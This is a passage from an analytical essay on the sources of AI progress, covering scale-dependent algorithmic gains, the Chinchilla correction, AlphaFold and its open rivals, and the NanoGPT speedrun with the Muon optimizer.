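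Earlier studies disagree on whether a change of design can alter the slope. Droppo and Elibol (2021) found that transformers also improve faster than LSTMs in modelling speech, while Hestness and colleagues (2017) saw little change in slope across designs. On balance, the transformer's advantage very probably grows with scale, but nobody knows whether it is closer to a factor of 500 or 10,000 for a large model.

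### The Chinchilla correction

The second scale-dependent change corrected a mistake in how developers split a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule that put most of any extra compute into a larger model. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and training text should grow in roughly equal proportion, and they trained a model called Chinchilla on that principle. Later studies traced Kaplan's error to small test models, a parameter count that left out those that turn tokens into numbers, and a warm-up phase of fixed length at the start of each run.

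Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of the error from Hoffmann's formula for the loss,

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Adding parameters shrinks the second term and adding text shrinks the third. Since compute is about 6 × N × D, more of one means less of the other. For a budget of 10²³ FLOP, the two rules give very different models:

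| | Kaplan's rule | Chinchilla's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 220 billion | 15 billion |
| Training tokens | 75 billion | 1.1 trillion |
| Predicted loss | 2.12 | 2.01 |

Chinchilla's rule would reach a loss of 2.12 with about a seventh of the compute, though the difference in loss looks small. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the two rules recommend nearly the same model, so the correction saves almost no compute. It reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and by a factor of nearly 10 at 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

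This pattern may explain why the error survived for two years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives two reasons: the error did little harm until training runs became very large, and exposing it took a series of expensive runs. A university group with a few graphics processors could have followed Kaplan's rule indefinitely without noticing the error.

The calculation assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022 and Chinchilla's rule afterwards. For many models, nobody outside the laboratory knows whether they did, so 3.7 is better read as the gain to a developer who had mistakenly followed Kaplan's rule and then switched to Chinchilla's.

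### Better data as a rival explanation

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, objects to the term "algorithmic progress". In a passage quoted in the linkpost *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, he points out that forecasters use the term for whatever progress remains after they subtract the effect of compute. That remainder includes the effect of better training text, which he thinks accounts for most of it.

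Epoch AI finds much of this persuasive. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency had improved tenfold a year, the later model would be about a million times as efficient. The two designs don't differ enough to make that plausible. Over those years, developers also moved from raw web pages to filtered and often machine-written text, and they now spend billions of dollars on data. Distillation can save even more compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of Google's BERT model with 3% of its training compute.

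However, distillation saves compute only if the larger model's training isn't counted. It can explain how a follower catches up with less compute, but not how the first model reached that capability. Epoch AI also notes that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic text and still found very fast progress.

Better data and scale dependence conflict less than they seem to, because they explain different measurements. Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same text and measured loss, so their experiments could not measure the effect of better data. They took a figure for it from another study, in which most common web datasets were within a factor of three of one another, although its developers claimed a factor of ten for their best dataset. Better data should matter more for scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning, since developers can choose text that teaches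 those skills. Epoch AI writes that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. Better data fits that observation better than scale dependence does, because a gain that depends on growing compute cannot explain it.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on Dwarkesh Patel's site in September 2026, describes an experiment that separates the influence of the model from that of the data. The model changed from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a recent open design, and the data changed from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection filtered with the help of a trained classifier. On what the post calls a naive reading, most of the progress from 2019 to 2024 came from better data engineering. Because the comparison starts with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, it does not measure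 the effect of the change from LSTMs. For the years after 2017, the experiment and Gundlach's ablations both indicate that refinements to the transformer itself contributed little.

Andrej Karpathy's nanochat provides a rough check on how these influences might combine. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks with $73 of training, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* divides this roughly 600-fold reduction in cost into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for more efficient use of the chips and 8 for better data. Nobody measured these factors separately, so data may have played a large role, but other divisions would also fit the total.

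Forethought makes the opposite criticism, arguing that Gundlach and colleagues understate scale dependence because they gave mixture of experts a constant gain of 2. Two later studies found that this gain grows with compute, one putting it at 7 times at 10²² FLOP and the other at 20 times at 10²⁰ FLOP. The studies disagree about the size of the gain, since the larger estimate is for the smaller scale. Some improvements may also shrink with scale. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training text helped small runs but became a disadvantage with enough compute.

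Forethought also recalculates progress with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The gain from 2017 to 2025 is then 155-fold instead of 21,400-fold, and efficiency doubles every 13 months instead of every 7. Almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from the original switch to the transformer, so progress at fixed compute was much slower still for anyone already using one. The 155-fold figure is itself uncertain. In one passage, Gundlach and colleagues put progress at this scale at only about 20-fold, which is hard to reconcile with the 26-fold gain they measured in smaller runs.

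### Why the annual estimates differ

Epoch AI has collected estimates of how much training efficiency improves each year. They come from two papers by Ho and colleagues (2024, 2025), Scher (2025), and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025).

| Estimate | Gain per year | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3× | 2× to 40× |
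| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Scher, 2025 | 20× (median of the measurements: 16×) | 2× to 200× |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10× | 2× to 50× |

The choice of rate greatly affects a forecast. Over three years, a threefold annual improvement compounds to a 27-fold gain, and a 16-fold annual improvement compounds to about 4,100-fold. Gundlach and colleagues' 6,930-fold gain, spread over the eleven years from 2012, comes to 2.2-fold a year.

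The estimates differ partly because the studies measure different things. The 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues covers only pretraining. The other three also capture some of the gains from later training stages, and Epoch AI's best guess is meant to include all of those gains. Later stages have improved models a great deal. By one estimate, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, matched the gain from a tenfold increase in pretraining compute on some benchmarks. Benchmark scores can overstate progress, though, when developers train models for the tests.

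The methods are also fragile. Some researchers pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it over time, and fit a line to their training compute. With only a few models, the line can take almost any slope. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. A line through these two models would imply a fivefold gain in efficiency each month, or a factor of more than 200 million in a year.

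Other researchers fit a statistical model to the whole dataset, which usually requires assuming that every laboratory has equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption is a serious error, because laboratories that use more compute may also have better methods. According to Gundlach and colleagues, correcting for it could lower the 22,000 figure by about a factor of ten. In Epoch AI's essay, a researcher who helped produce the original estimate calls the objection potentially devastating.

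Most of these studies also leave out scale dependence. If developers had adopted the transformer in 2017 and then changed only the size of their training runs, their efficiency relative to an LSTM would still have appeared to grow every year. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example with mixture-of-experts models trained on ever more compute. Efficiency grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary transformers, over which they assume a constant gain of 2. The standard estimates of algorithmic progress therefore do not show how fast laboratories find new ideas, because they include the effect of growing compute on old ones.

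Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that his figure probably counts some gains twice, for example when engineers restore efficiency that a company lost by connecting more chips. Amodei has extensive experience training language models and the paper's author acknowledges having none, but Anthropic does not publish the figures that would settle the question.

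### One idea at different scales

If algorithms improve threefold a year, the transformer's 6-fold gain at 10¹⁵ FLOP equals about a year and a half of ordinary progress, its 28-fold gain at 10¹⁷ equals three years, and its 91-fold gain at the compute levels of 2017 equals a little over four. The same design therefore looks like a good incremental improvement in a very small experiment and a discontinuity in a large one. The threefold rate already includes the transformer's contribution, so progress before 2017 was probably slower and the jump, measured in years, larger. However, these gains are relative to an LSTM, and systems such as Facebook's may have been closer to the transformer.

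Publication benefited some more than others. A student who read the 2017 paper and trained a tiny model gained a factor of 6, while a company that could afford 10²² FLOP gained a factor of hundreds or thousands. DeepMind's larger compute budget had also given it an advantage over UCL, but with the transformer this kind of advantage was harder to foresee, because the idea itself became more valuable as the budget grew.

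Small tests can therefore miss important ideas. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a transformer needs, appeared in 2019. At first, researchers tested it mainly on small models for which memory was not a problem. Josephson and his colleagues measured no gain in training efficiency from it on a model with 165 million parameters. It became valuable later, when models grew large enough to run short of memory.

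Forethought argues that growing compute also makes such ideas easier to find. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM by perhaps a hundredfold, and a researcher would need little judgement to notice. Groups with similar budgets are therefore more likely to discover the same idea independently. But Alex Paino, who worked on the pretraining of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good in small runs and disappoint in large ones, so a laboratory still has to pay for the larger test to find out whether an idea works at scale.

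## AlphaFold and the academic protein-structure groups

AlphaFold 2 is the strongest candidate for an AI result that differed in kind from what came before. In November 2020, DeepMind's program predicted protein shapes far more accurately than any of the dozens of university groups that had worked on the problem for years. No other group was close, whereas a university group had independently found the central idea of AlphaGo Zero. Still, many of AlphaFold 2's ingredients came from universities, and one university laboratory built a nearly as accurate program within eight months of hearing an outline of the method.

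### The problem and the contest

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, that folds into a specific three-dimensional shape. The chain is often a few hundred residues long. Reading the order of the residues is easy, but measuring the shape, for instance by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein, can take months or years. Structure prediction is the attempt to calculate the shape from the order of the residues. AlphaFold does not address the separate problem of how the chain moves while it folds.

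The field tests its programs every two years at CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. The organisers collect structures that laboratories have measured but not yet released. They give contestants only the amino-acid sequences, so that contestants cannot train on the answers.

The main score is the global distance test, GDT_TS or simply GDT. Assessors lay the predicted shape over the measured one and count the percentage of residues that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (Å) of their true positions. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the size of an atom. The score is the average of the four percentages:

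GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

If 40% of residues are within 1 Å, 70% within 2 Å, 90% within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å, the score is 75. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who competed in 2018, wrote the essays *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018) and *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020) after the two contests that DeepMind won. As a rough guide, he puts random predictions at about 20, the right general shape at 50 and an accurate overall shape at 70. Scores above 90 mean the small details are right too.

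### How large the jump was

Progress shows most clearly on the hardest targets, proteins that do not resemble any known structure:

| Contest | Best GDT on the hardest targets |
|---|---|
| About 2002 to 2012 | Almost no progress |
| CASP11, 2014 | Slightly higher |
| CASP12, 2016 | About 40 |
| CASP13, 2018 | About 58 (AlphaFold) |
| CASP14, 2020 | Usually above 80 (AlphaFold 2); next best below 60 |

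The figures for 2016 and 2018 come from *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13* (automatic-ally, 2018), a blog post based on AlQuraishi's essay. Those for 2020 come from *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, an account by participants. The figures are only roughly comparable because the targets change each time, but the organisers found the 2020 targets harder than those of the previous few contests.

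Across all targets, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4. It made the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets, while the first AlphaFold had done so for about a third in 2018. Only five of its 93 predictions scored below 70, and three of those were for proteins that were parts of larger complexes, which the program did not model. The assessors saw the predictions before they knew who had made them. One assessor, Nick Grishin, said in August 2020 that the group had either come close to solving the problem or cheated.

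Measured in points, the departure from trend was moderate. AlQuraishi estimated that the first AlphaFold improved on the previous contest by 1.8 times the recent average. Its 18-point rise implies an earlier average of about 10 points per contest. At that rate, the 2020 rise from 58 to above 80 would have taken more than four years instead of two, which just about qualifies as a discontinuity. But the two previous steps had also been large, since university groups improved about as much between 2014 and 2016 as DeepMind did in 2018. Extrapolating from those two steps alone would have given a forecast in the mid-70s for 2020.

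Measuring the result in points understates it, because experts expected the last details to be much harder to predict than the general shape. In 2018 AlQuraishi, a well-informed competitor, publicly guessed that the median score would reach 70 to 90 by 2022. He later recalled that he had not expected scores above 90 on most targets until the late 2020s, so DeepMind reached that level most of a decade before he expected. He had also expected a median error of 4 Å by 2022. The next best group in 2020 was about on course for that, while AlphaFold 2's median error was 1.6 Å.

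### What the universities had already found

The most useful clue to a protein's shape comes from evolution. When a mutation changes one residue, a second mutation in a residue that touches it can restore the fit between them. Residues that touch therefore tend to change together, even if they are far apart along the chain. To find these residues, researchers line up the sequences of related proteins from many species in a multiple sequence alignment, one per row, and look for columns that vary together.

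From about 2011, academic groups developed statistical methods that identified these pairs well enough to predict contacts (residues within 8 Å of each other). A second program then searched for a shape that fitted the contacts. Jinbo Xu's group later improved the contact predictions by using a deep residual network to process all pairs at once. DeepMind used the same kind of network in AlphaGo Zero.

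A few weeks before the 2018 results came out, Xu posted a paper on predicting distances instead of contacts. DeepMind had done the same for its first AlphaFold, apparently independently. Xu kept only the most likely distance for each pair of amino acids, while DeepMind used the whole range of probabilities to build a smooth energy landscape for each protein. It then adjusted the chain's shape to lower the energy until the shape settled. DeepMind's researchers had tried more complicated folding methods first, and discovered halfway through the contest that this simple one was enough.

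The first AlphaFold was thus a good example of accumulated progress. *Protein structure prediction using multiple deep neural networks* lists David Jones, who had developed one of the academic contact-prediction methods, as a co-author. AlQuraishi attributed about half the gain to a few simple ideas and half to the engineering of the network.

### What was new in AlphaFold 2

For the second version, DeepMind replaced most of this design. It works in five steps:

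1. The program collects related sequences and sets up two tables. One has a row for each sequence and a column for each residue, and the other has an entry for every pair of residues.
2. A stack of attention layers, the Evoformer, updates both tables together. Patterns in the sequences change the estimates for pairs, and the estimates for pairs change which sequences and positions receive attention.
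3. A second network, the structure module, treats each residue as a small rigid body and moves and rotates it into place. Its output is a set of coordinates for every atom except hydrogen.
4. The program feeds the result back into the network and repeats the calculation several times.
5. During training, errors in the final coordinates adjust the parameters of every stage. This is end-to-end training.

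Earlier programs reduced the alignment to statistics about pairs of residues before giving it to the network, which discarded any pattern involving three or more residues. They also predicted each distance separately, so the distances could contradict one another. For example, a program could predict that residue A is 5 Å from B, B is 6 Å from C, and A is 20 Å from C, which is impossible. A separate program had to repair such errors. A network that predicts coordinates cannot produce this contradiction, and training it on them improves the predicted shape directly.

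*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, DeepMind's July 2021 paper, lists other new features. The network learns to fill in hidden parts of the alignment, estimates its own accuracy, and trains partly on its own predictions for proteins whose structures nobody has measured.

Several of these ideas had simpler precedents. AlQuraishi and, separately, John Ingraham and colleagues had built end-to-end predictors in 2018, but both predictors used less evolutionary information and were not competitive with the best programs. Other researchers had developed networks that handle rotations in space correctly. AlQuraishi's group had spent two years applying such networks to proteins, and he writes that heavy computing requirements slowed the work.

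He considers the direct use of the whole alignment the most important change. *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction*, a review, calls the architecture quite different from all earlier ones, including the first AlphaFold. AlphaFold 2 therefore had a better claim to novelty than its predecessor, although much of what was new was making known ideas work together. No other group had a combination nearly as accurate.

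### RoseTTAFold, built from an outline

At the CASP14 meeting, DeepMind explained its method only in general terms. AlQuraishi complained that its presentation barely resembled a methods talk, whereas in 2018 DeepMind had given enough detail for many groups to reproduce its results right away. A writer on Blopig, a protein bioinformatics blog, warned that the paper describing the method might take more than a year to appear.

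*Deep Learning-Based Advances in Protein Structure Prediction*, a review from May 2021, records what outsiders had learned by then. They knew that DeepMind had trained the network end to end on about 170,000 proteins, that attention layers repeatedly updated information about the sequences and about pairs of residues, and that the last stage had three-dimensional geometry built into it. Competitors therefore knew which parts to build but had to work out most of the details themselves.

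David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, which had come second at CASP14, tried network designs based on related ideas. The best became RoseTTAFold, which has three tracks, for the sequence, the distances between residues and the coordinates, and passes information among them. The laboratory published *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* on 15 July 2021, seven and a half months after the CASP14 meeting. DeepMind's paper came out the same month, so the Baker laboratory had done the work without it.

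RoseTTAFold's laboratory described its accuracy as "approaching" that of AlphaFold 2. It also needed less computing. DeepMind had trained on about 128 TPUs for several weeks and then used between 5 and 40 GPUs for hours or days to predict a single protein, an amount that puzzled AlQuraishi. *AI-driven insights into protein misfolding and innate immunity in neurodegenerative diseases*, a 2026 review, credits RoseTTAFold with relatively quick predictions at lower cost.

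The Baker laboratory was unusually well prepared because it already had a program very similar to the first AlphaFold. Most other groups would have needed longer. The laboratory also learned that high accuracy was possible at the same time as it learned roughly how DeepMind had achieved it, so its speed doesn't show how much progress it would have made from the demonstration alone.

A laboratory can be many years ahead of what others would discover on their own and still have a lead of only months once it has shown the result and described the main parts of its method. If AlQuraishi's earlier expectations were right, universities would have needed until the late 2020s to reach AlphaFold 2's accuracy independently. After DeepMind's announcement, a university laboratory came close in less than eight months.

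### Why the universities did not get there first

In 2018 AlQuraishi called DeepMind's victory an indictment of academic science. He estimated that perhaps a few hundred academics were working on the problem, compared with about ten people at DeepMind. He attributed the result mainly to secrecy. Academic groups tended to keep their discoveries to themselves until the next contest, so they shared their best ideas only once every two years. Xu's group predicted distances well but had a simple folding program, while Yang Zhang's group, which came second, had an advanced folding program but still used contacts instead of distances. AlQuraishi thought the two groups together knew enough to build a system that might have rivalled the first AlphaFold.

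The 2020 results support the idea that sharing what the groups already knew would have brought the first AlphaFold's accuracy sooner, but they give little sign that it would have produced AlphaFold 2. On the hardest targets, the next best predictions after AlphaFold 2's scored nearly as high as DeepMind's had in 2018, so the universities could catch up with the first AlphaFold once they knew its method. But they had known that method for two years and were still more than 20 points behind AlphaFold 2.

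AlQuraishi also pointed to the shortage of professional software engineers in universities. RoseTTAFold is evidence against a simple version of this explanation, because a university laboratory built this near match quickly once it knew the main parts. Engineering may have mattered more for finding the design than for building it. DeepMind tested and discarded many complicated components while developing the first AlphaFold, and AlQuraishi doubts that it would have found the simple final ideas without the staff and computers to try so many alternatives.

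In his second essay, he credited the people first and the organisation second. DeepMind's researchers stayed in their jobs for years, had few administrative duties and worked towards a common goal. Eighteen of them shared first authorship of the contest abstract, which would be unusual in a university, where students and postdocs have to build individual reputations. Structure prediction also suited such a team because it had plenty of data and an agreed way to score predictions.

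These explanations are plausible, but a single victory cannot show which of them mattered, because DeepMind differed from the universities in its people, money and organisation all at once. AlQuraishi was also a competitor whose own method had lost, so he knew the alternatives in detail but could not see DeepMind's failed projects. He thought the same approach would work poorly on problems where the hard part is deciding what to ask.

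### AlphaFold 3 and its open counterparts

DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company also owned by Alphabet, published AlphaFold 3 in May 2024. It predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including DNA, RNA and possible drugs. The journal article described the method, but DeepMind did not release the code until November, and then only for non-commercial use. Anyone who wants the trained parameters still has to request them. *Blitz* (2026), which presents a faster way to run such models, tells users to obtain their own authorised AlphaFold 3 parameters.

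Other groups did not wait for the code. The dates below are those of their preprints, as cited in *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026), the paper on the open model OpenDDE:

| Model | Developer | Preprint | Months after AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery | October 2024 | 5 |
| Boltz-1 | Researchers at MIT | November 2024 | 6 |
| Protenix | ByteDance | January 2025 | 8 |
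| Protenix-v2 | ByteDance | April 2026 | 23 |
| ESMFold2 | Biohub | June 2026 | 25 |
| OpenDDE | Aureka | July 2026 | 26 |

Facebook needed about five to eight months to match AlphaGo Zero from DeepMind's papers, but the first models to use AlphaFold 3's published ideas did not match it on every task. Other models caught up fastest at placing small molecules, the kind found in most drugs. *Pearl* (2025) reports success rates on the Runs N' Poses benchmark of 74.4% for AlphaFold 3 and 74.3% for Boltz-1x, an improved version of Boltz-1. Pearl's developers were promoting their own model, which scored higher, and had no obvious reason to favour either of the others. Boltz-1x matched AlphaFold 3 on this test at most 17 months after AlphaFold 3 appeared.

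Progress took longer on antibodies, which are proteins that recognise specific targets. Predicting how an antibody fits its target matters for designing many modern drugs. OpenFold3, another open model, comes from a consortium that includes AlQuraishi's laboratory. In tests summarised in Neurosnap's *OpenFold3*, the model was only slightly less accurate than AlphaFold 3 on single proteins but much weaker on antibodies.

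Tamarind Bio's *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3* found that many earlier claims to match AlphaFold 3 had failed in independent tests. The company then tested the 2026 models on 172 antibody interfaces. OpenDDE predicted 76.1% of them acceptably, ESMFold2 71.1% and Protenix-v2 67.1%, compared with a published figure of 47.9% for AlphaFold 3. On a stricter set designed to keep recent structures out of training, OpenDDE led AlphaFold 3 by only 64.5% to 60.9%, and Protenix-v2 fell behind at 58.2%. Tamarind offers these models to its customers and did not rerun AlphaFold 3 itself, so the exact margins are uncertain.

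The open models took about two years to overtake AlphaFold 3 on antibodies. This partly explains why experts disagree about whether they have caught up. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) still rates AlphaFold 3 above Boltz at predicting structures, but finds Boltz-2, released in June 2025, more useful in one respect because it also estimates how strongly a drug binds to its target, which AlphaFold 3 does not.

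### Isomorphic's unpublished system

In 2020, AlQuraishi predicted that work on proteins and small molecules might be kept secret because of its commercial value. On 10 February 2026, Isomorphic Labs announced the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE), a successor to AlphaFold 3, but did not release the model, the code or most of the method. Its 27-page report consists mainly of results.

Isomorphic Labs (2026) claims that IsoDDE is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the part of the Runs N' Poses benchmark that least resembles the training data. On 334 antibody cases, the company reports that IsoDDE made 2.3 times as many high-quality predictions as AlphaFold 3 and 19.8 times as many as Boltz-2. It also claims that IsoDDE predicts binding strength better than physics-based simulations, which are slow and need a measured structure to start from.

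AlQuraishi told *Nature* that the new AI from DeepMind's drug spin-off was "a major advance, on the scale of an AlphaFold4". He was most impressed by its results on unfamiliar drug molecules, which suggested to him that the company had "done something pretty novel". But he added that outsiders knew nothing of the details. Scientific American reprinted the article as *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*.

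Private data could be part of the explanation. Diego del Alamo of Takeda Pharmaceuticals pointed out that Isomorphic had sought access to drug companies' unpublished structures, and that nobody outside the company knew how much these had contributed. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2, doubted that private data was essential, because his own team was still finding large gains in public data. Isomorphic's president, Max Jaderberg, attributed the result to a combination of compute, data and algorithms, which does not show how much each contributed.

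Independent scientists could check that the benchmarks were sensible and test Boltz-2 on them, but they could not run IsoDDE or see its training data. amorehead noted in *Introducing IsoDDE, ready or not* that even paid access through an interface would have allowed outsiders to test the claims. DeepMind had also withheld most of AlphaFold 2's details at first, but CASP's organisers had tested that program on unpublished structures. Isomorphic chose its own tests. One used the binding task from CASP16, which had been blind for the contestants but was no longer blind by 2026. In another, the company showed that IsoDDE could find a hidden pocket on the protein cereblon, but other researchers had already discovered this pocket in the laboratory.

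OpenDDE appeared five months after IsoDDE and claims "IsoDDE-level" accuracy. The claim mainly concerns protein-protein complexes, including those with antibodies, though OpenDDE is still less accurate than IsoDDE on antibodies in the paper's own comparison. Its developers say that the model is not optimised for drug molecules, and that accuracy on protein-protein complexes hardly predicted accuracy on protein-drug complexes, or the reverse.

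They tripled the width of AlphaFold 3's main network, made several smaller changes and trained the model for about 414,000 GPU-hours. Across six models from different groups, antibody accuracy rose with the scale of training. Those models also differ in data and design, so the comparison is weak evidence, but it suggests that much of IsoDDE's gain on antibodies could have come from scale. The comparison provides little evidence about unfamiliar drug molecules, where AlQuraishi saw signs of a new idea.

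Others had also been improving predictions for drug molecules. Four months before Isomorphic's announcement, Pearl scored 85.2% on the full Runs N' Poses benchmark, compared with AlphaFold 3's 74.4%. Isomorphic's headline comparison covers only the hardest part of the benchmark, so the two results cannot be used to rank the systems. Pearl's result still makes it less likely that only Isomorphic was making progress.

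IsoDDE was still proprietary when Isomorphic Labs announced $5 billion of new funding on 17 November 2026. The company reported positive preclinical results but, according to BioSpace's *Isomorphic Labs breaks biotech VC fundraising record with $5B series C*, had not disclosed any clinical programme. In the same month, *STORM* (2026), a paper on predicting binding strength, left IsoDDE out of its comparisons despite the system's record scores. The researchers did not know what data IsoDDE had been trained on, so they could not tell whether it had a better method or had learned from better data. They used Boltz-2 as their reference instead.

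## The NanoGPT speedrun and the Muon optimizer

The NanoGPT speedrun is an open competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants publish the code behind their records, unlike Isomorphic Labs, which published scores without a method. Between May 2024 and June 2026, more than 80 records brought the best time down from 45 minutes to about 77 seconds. Most of the improvements were small. One was a new optimizer called Muon, which Keller Jordan, the competition's founder, introduced in October 2024. Nine months later, the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI released a trillion-parameter model that it had trained with a version of Muon.

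### The competition

The model has about 124 million parameters, like the smallest version of GPT-2, and trains on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. A run counts if the model's loss on held-out web text is at most 3.28, equivalent to giving the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 3.8%. The rules in *Modded-NanoGPT*, the competition's repository, forbid changes to the stream of text but allow nearly any other change. The loss varies by chance from run to run, so contestants normally have to repeat a run enough times to show that the average loss meets the target.

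| Date | Best time | Main changes since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2024 | 45 minutes | Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of GPT-2 |
| 14 October 2024 | 15.2 minutes | Tuned learning rate, newer position encoding, Muon, newer activation and normalisation |
| 19 November 2024 | 5.03 minutes | Extra connections between layers, a new attention library |
| 16 January 2025 | 2.99 minutes | Extra embeddings in the attention layers, lower numerical precision |
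| 24 October 2025 | 2.35 minutes | Faster communication between GPUs, many small adjustments |
| March 2026 | 1.43 minutes | New attention and embedding designs, faster low-level code |
| June 2026 | 1.29 minutes | Further small changes by people and by an AI system |

The record time barely changed between January and July 2025. It then fell by 20% in three months, and according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, many of the ideas responsible had not appeared outside the repository.

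### What the small steps add up to

If every step cuts the training time by 3%, the time after *n* steps is 0.97ⁿ of the original. A twentyfold speed-up then takes

n = ln 20 / −ln 0.97 ≈ 98 steps.

No single step would look like a breakthrough, but someone who saw only the first and last versions might assume there had been one.

The speedrun's steps were less even than this. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026, which together made training 31 times as fast. The average step cut training time by about 4.4%, but the first 19 improvements cut it by an average of 13% each and the later ones by little more than 1%. Five of the early records together made training five times as fast.

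Sorting the 40 improvements up to October 2025 by their main change gives a rough breakdown:

| Kind of change | Records | Speed-up | Share in log terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 17 | 3.9× | 46% |
| Low-level code and numerical precision | 13 | 1.6× | 16% |
| Learning rate and batch size | 2 | 1.5× | 13% |
| Optimizer | 5 | 1.4× | 12% |
| Attention over longer stretches of text, with a new library | 1 | 1.4× | 12% |
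| Data handling | 2 | 1.03× | 1% |

Many records combine several changes, so sorting them differently would give different shares. For example, the largest step under "learning rate and batch size" also included a better position encoding. Data handling comes last partly because the rules keep the text fixed, so the speedrun can't test the claim that better data drives most progress.

Hans Gundlach, who co-wrote a paper tracing the transformer's growing advantage, analysed the competition in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*. He had Anthropic's Claude sort the records and also found that architecture contributed most. However, he attributes a factor of only about 1.1 to changes that save time without saving FLOP, while the table gives 1.6 for low-level code. Some changes that saved FLOP may have left the GPUs less busy, cancelling part of the gain from better code. His FLOP figures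 are also estimates by AI models.

The 45-minute baseline makes the total speedup look more inventive than it was. A maintainer wrote in the README's source text, preserved in Trendshift's *Modded-NanoGPT*, that Karpathy's code was meant to replicate GPT-2 and that many of the record-setting techniques were completely standard. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 to techniques contestants imported directly, 3.0 to techniques they adapted and only 1.6 to ideas they invented. The classification is subjective and METR made it with the help of an AI model, but the difference is large. Inventions became more common after the first 20 records. In January 2026, for instance, ClassicLarry saved 5.6 seconds, mostly by adding embeddings for pairs of neighbouring tokens (*New Record*, 2026).

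By then, gaining even a fraction of a second took a great deal of work. In May 2026 three Yale students cut the record from 81.8 to 81.2 seconds after trying ideas on a couple of dozen branches of the code. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) explains that attention partly copies a token's own information back to it, which the network already has. The students added a small adjustable gate to each attention calculation that lets the network subtract the copy. The gate improved learning just enough for them to shorten training from 1,440 steps to 1,410. They had found the underlying technique in a paper and on the leaderboard of another public competition, run by OpenAI. Most of their failed ideas replaced something that other contestants had tuned for months, whereas the gate was an addition and didn't have to beat a tuned component.

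### How Muon works

Training computes a gradient, which gives the change in loss for a small change in each parameter. The usual optimizer, Adam, scales the update of each parameter separately, according to the size of its recent gradients. Muon treats the parameters of a layer as a matrix that turns one list of numbers into another, and adjusts the update as a whole:

1. Muon adds the layer's newest gradient to a fading sum of the earlier ones. The result is the momentum matrix.
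2. It divides this matrix by its overall size and calls the result X.
3. Five times in a row, it replaces X with aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X, where a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. This is a Newton-Schulz iteration.
4. It multiplies X by the learning rate and subtracts the result from the layer's parameters.

Every matrix is a product U S Vᵀ, in which U and V preserve lengths and S stretches some directions more than others. The stretching factors are called singular values. The iteration leaves U and V alone and turns each singular value *s* into

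as + bs³ + cs⁵.

Suppose the momentum matrix has one singular value of 0.9 and another of 0.01. After five rounds they are about 0.68 and 0.70, so a direction that was 90 times weaker now has about the same weight. In a perfectly orthogonal matrix, both singular values would be 1. Jordan found that values between about 0.7 and 1.1 worked nearly as well, and chose coefficients that reach this range quickly. Calculating U and V exactly would have made the optimizer too slow to be useful.

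The usual explanation for why this helps is that a few strong directions dominate the momentum matrix. An ordinary update mostly follows those and barely moves along the others, even if the weak directions contain patterns the network still has to learn. A more formal argument is that if an update may change the layer's output by at most a fixed amount for any input of length 1, a multiple of UVᵀ reduces the loss fastest, at least for small steps. But the argument doesn't show that this is the right limit to impose, so the evidence for Muon is still mainly experimental.

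Muon's first record cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, a factor of 1.26, and improvements a week later brought the factor to 1.41. According to the repository for Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024), *Muon*, the optimizer gave a speed-up of 1.35.

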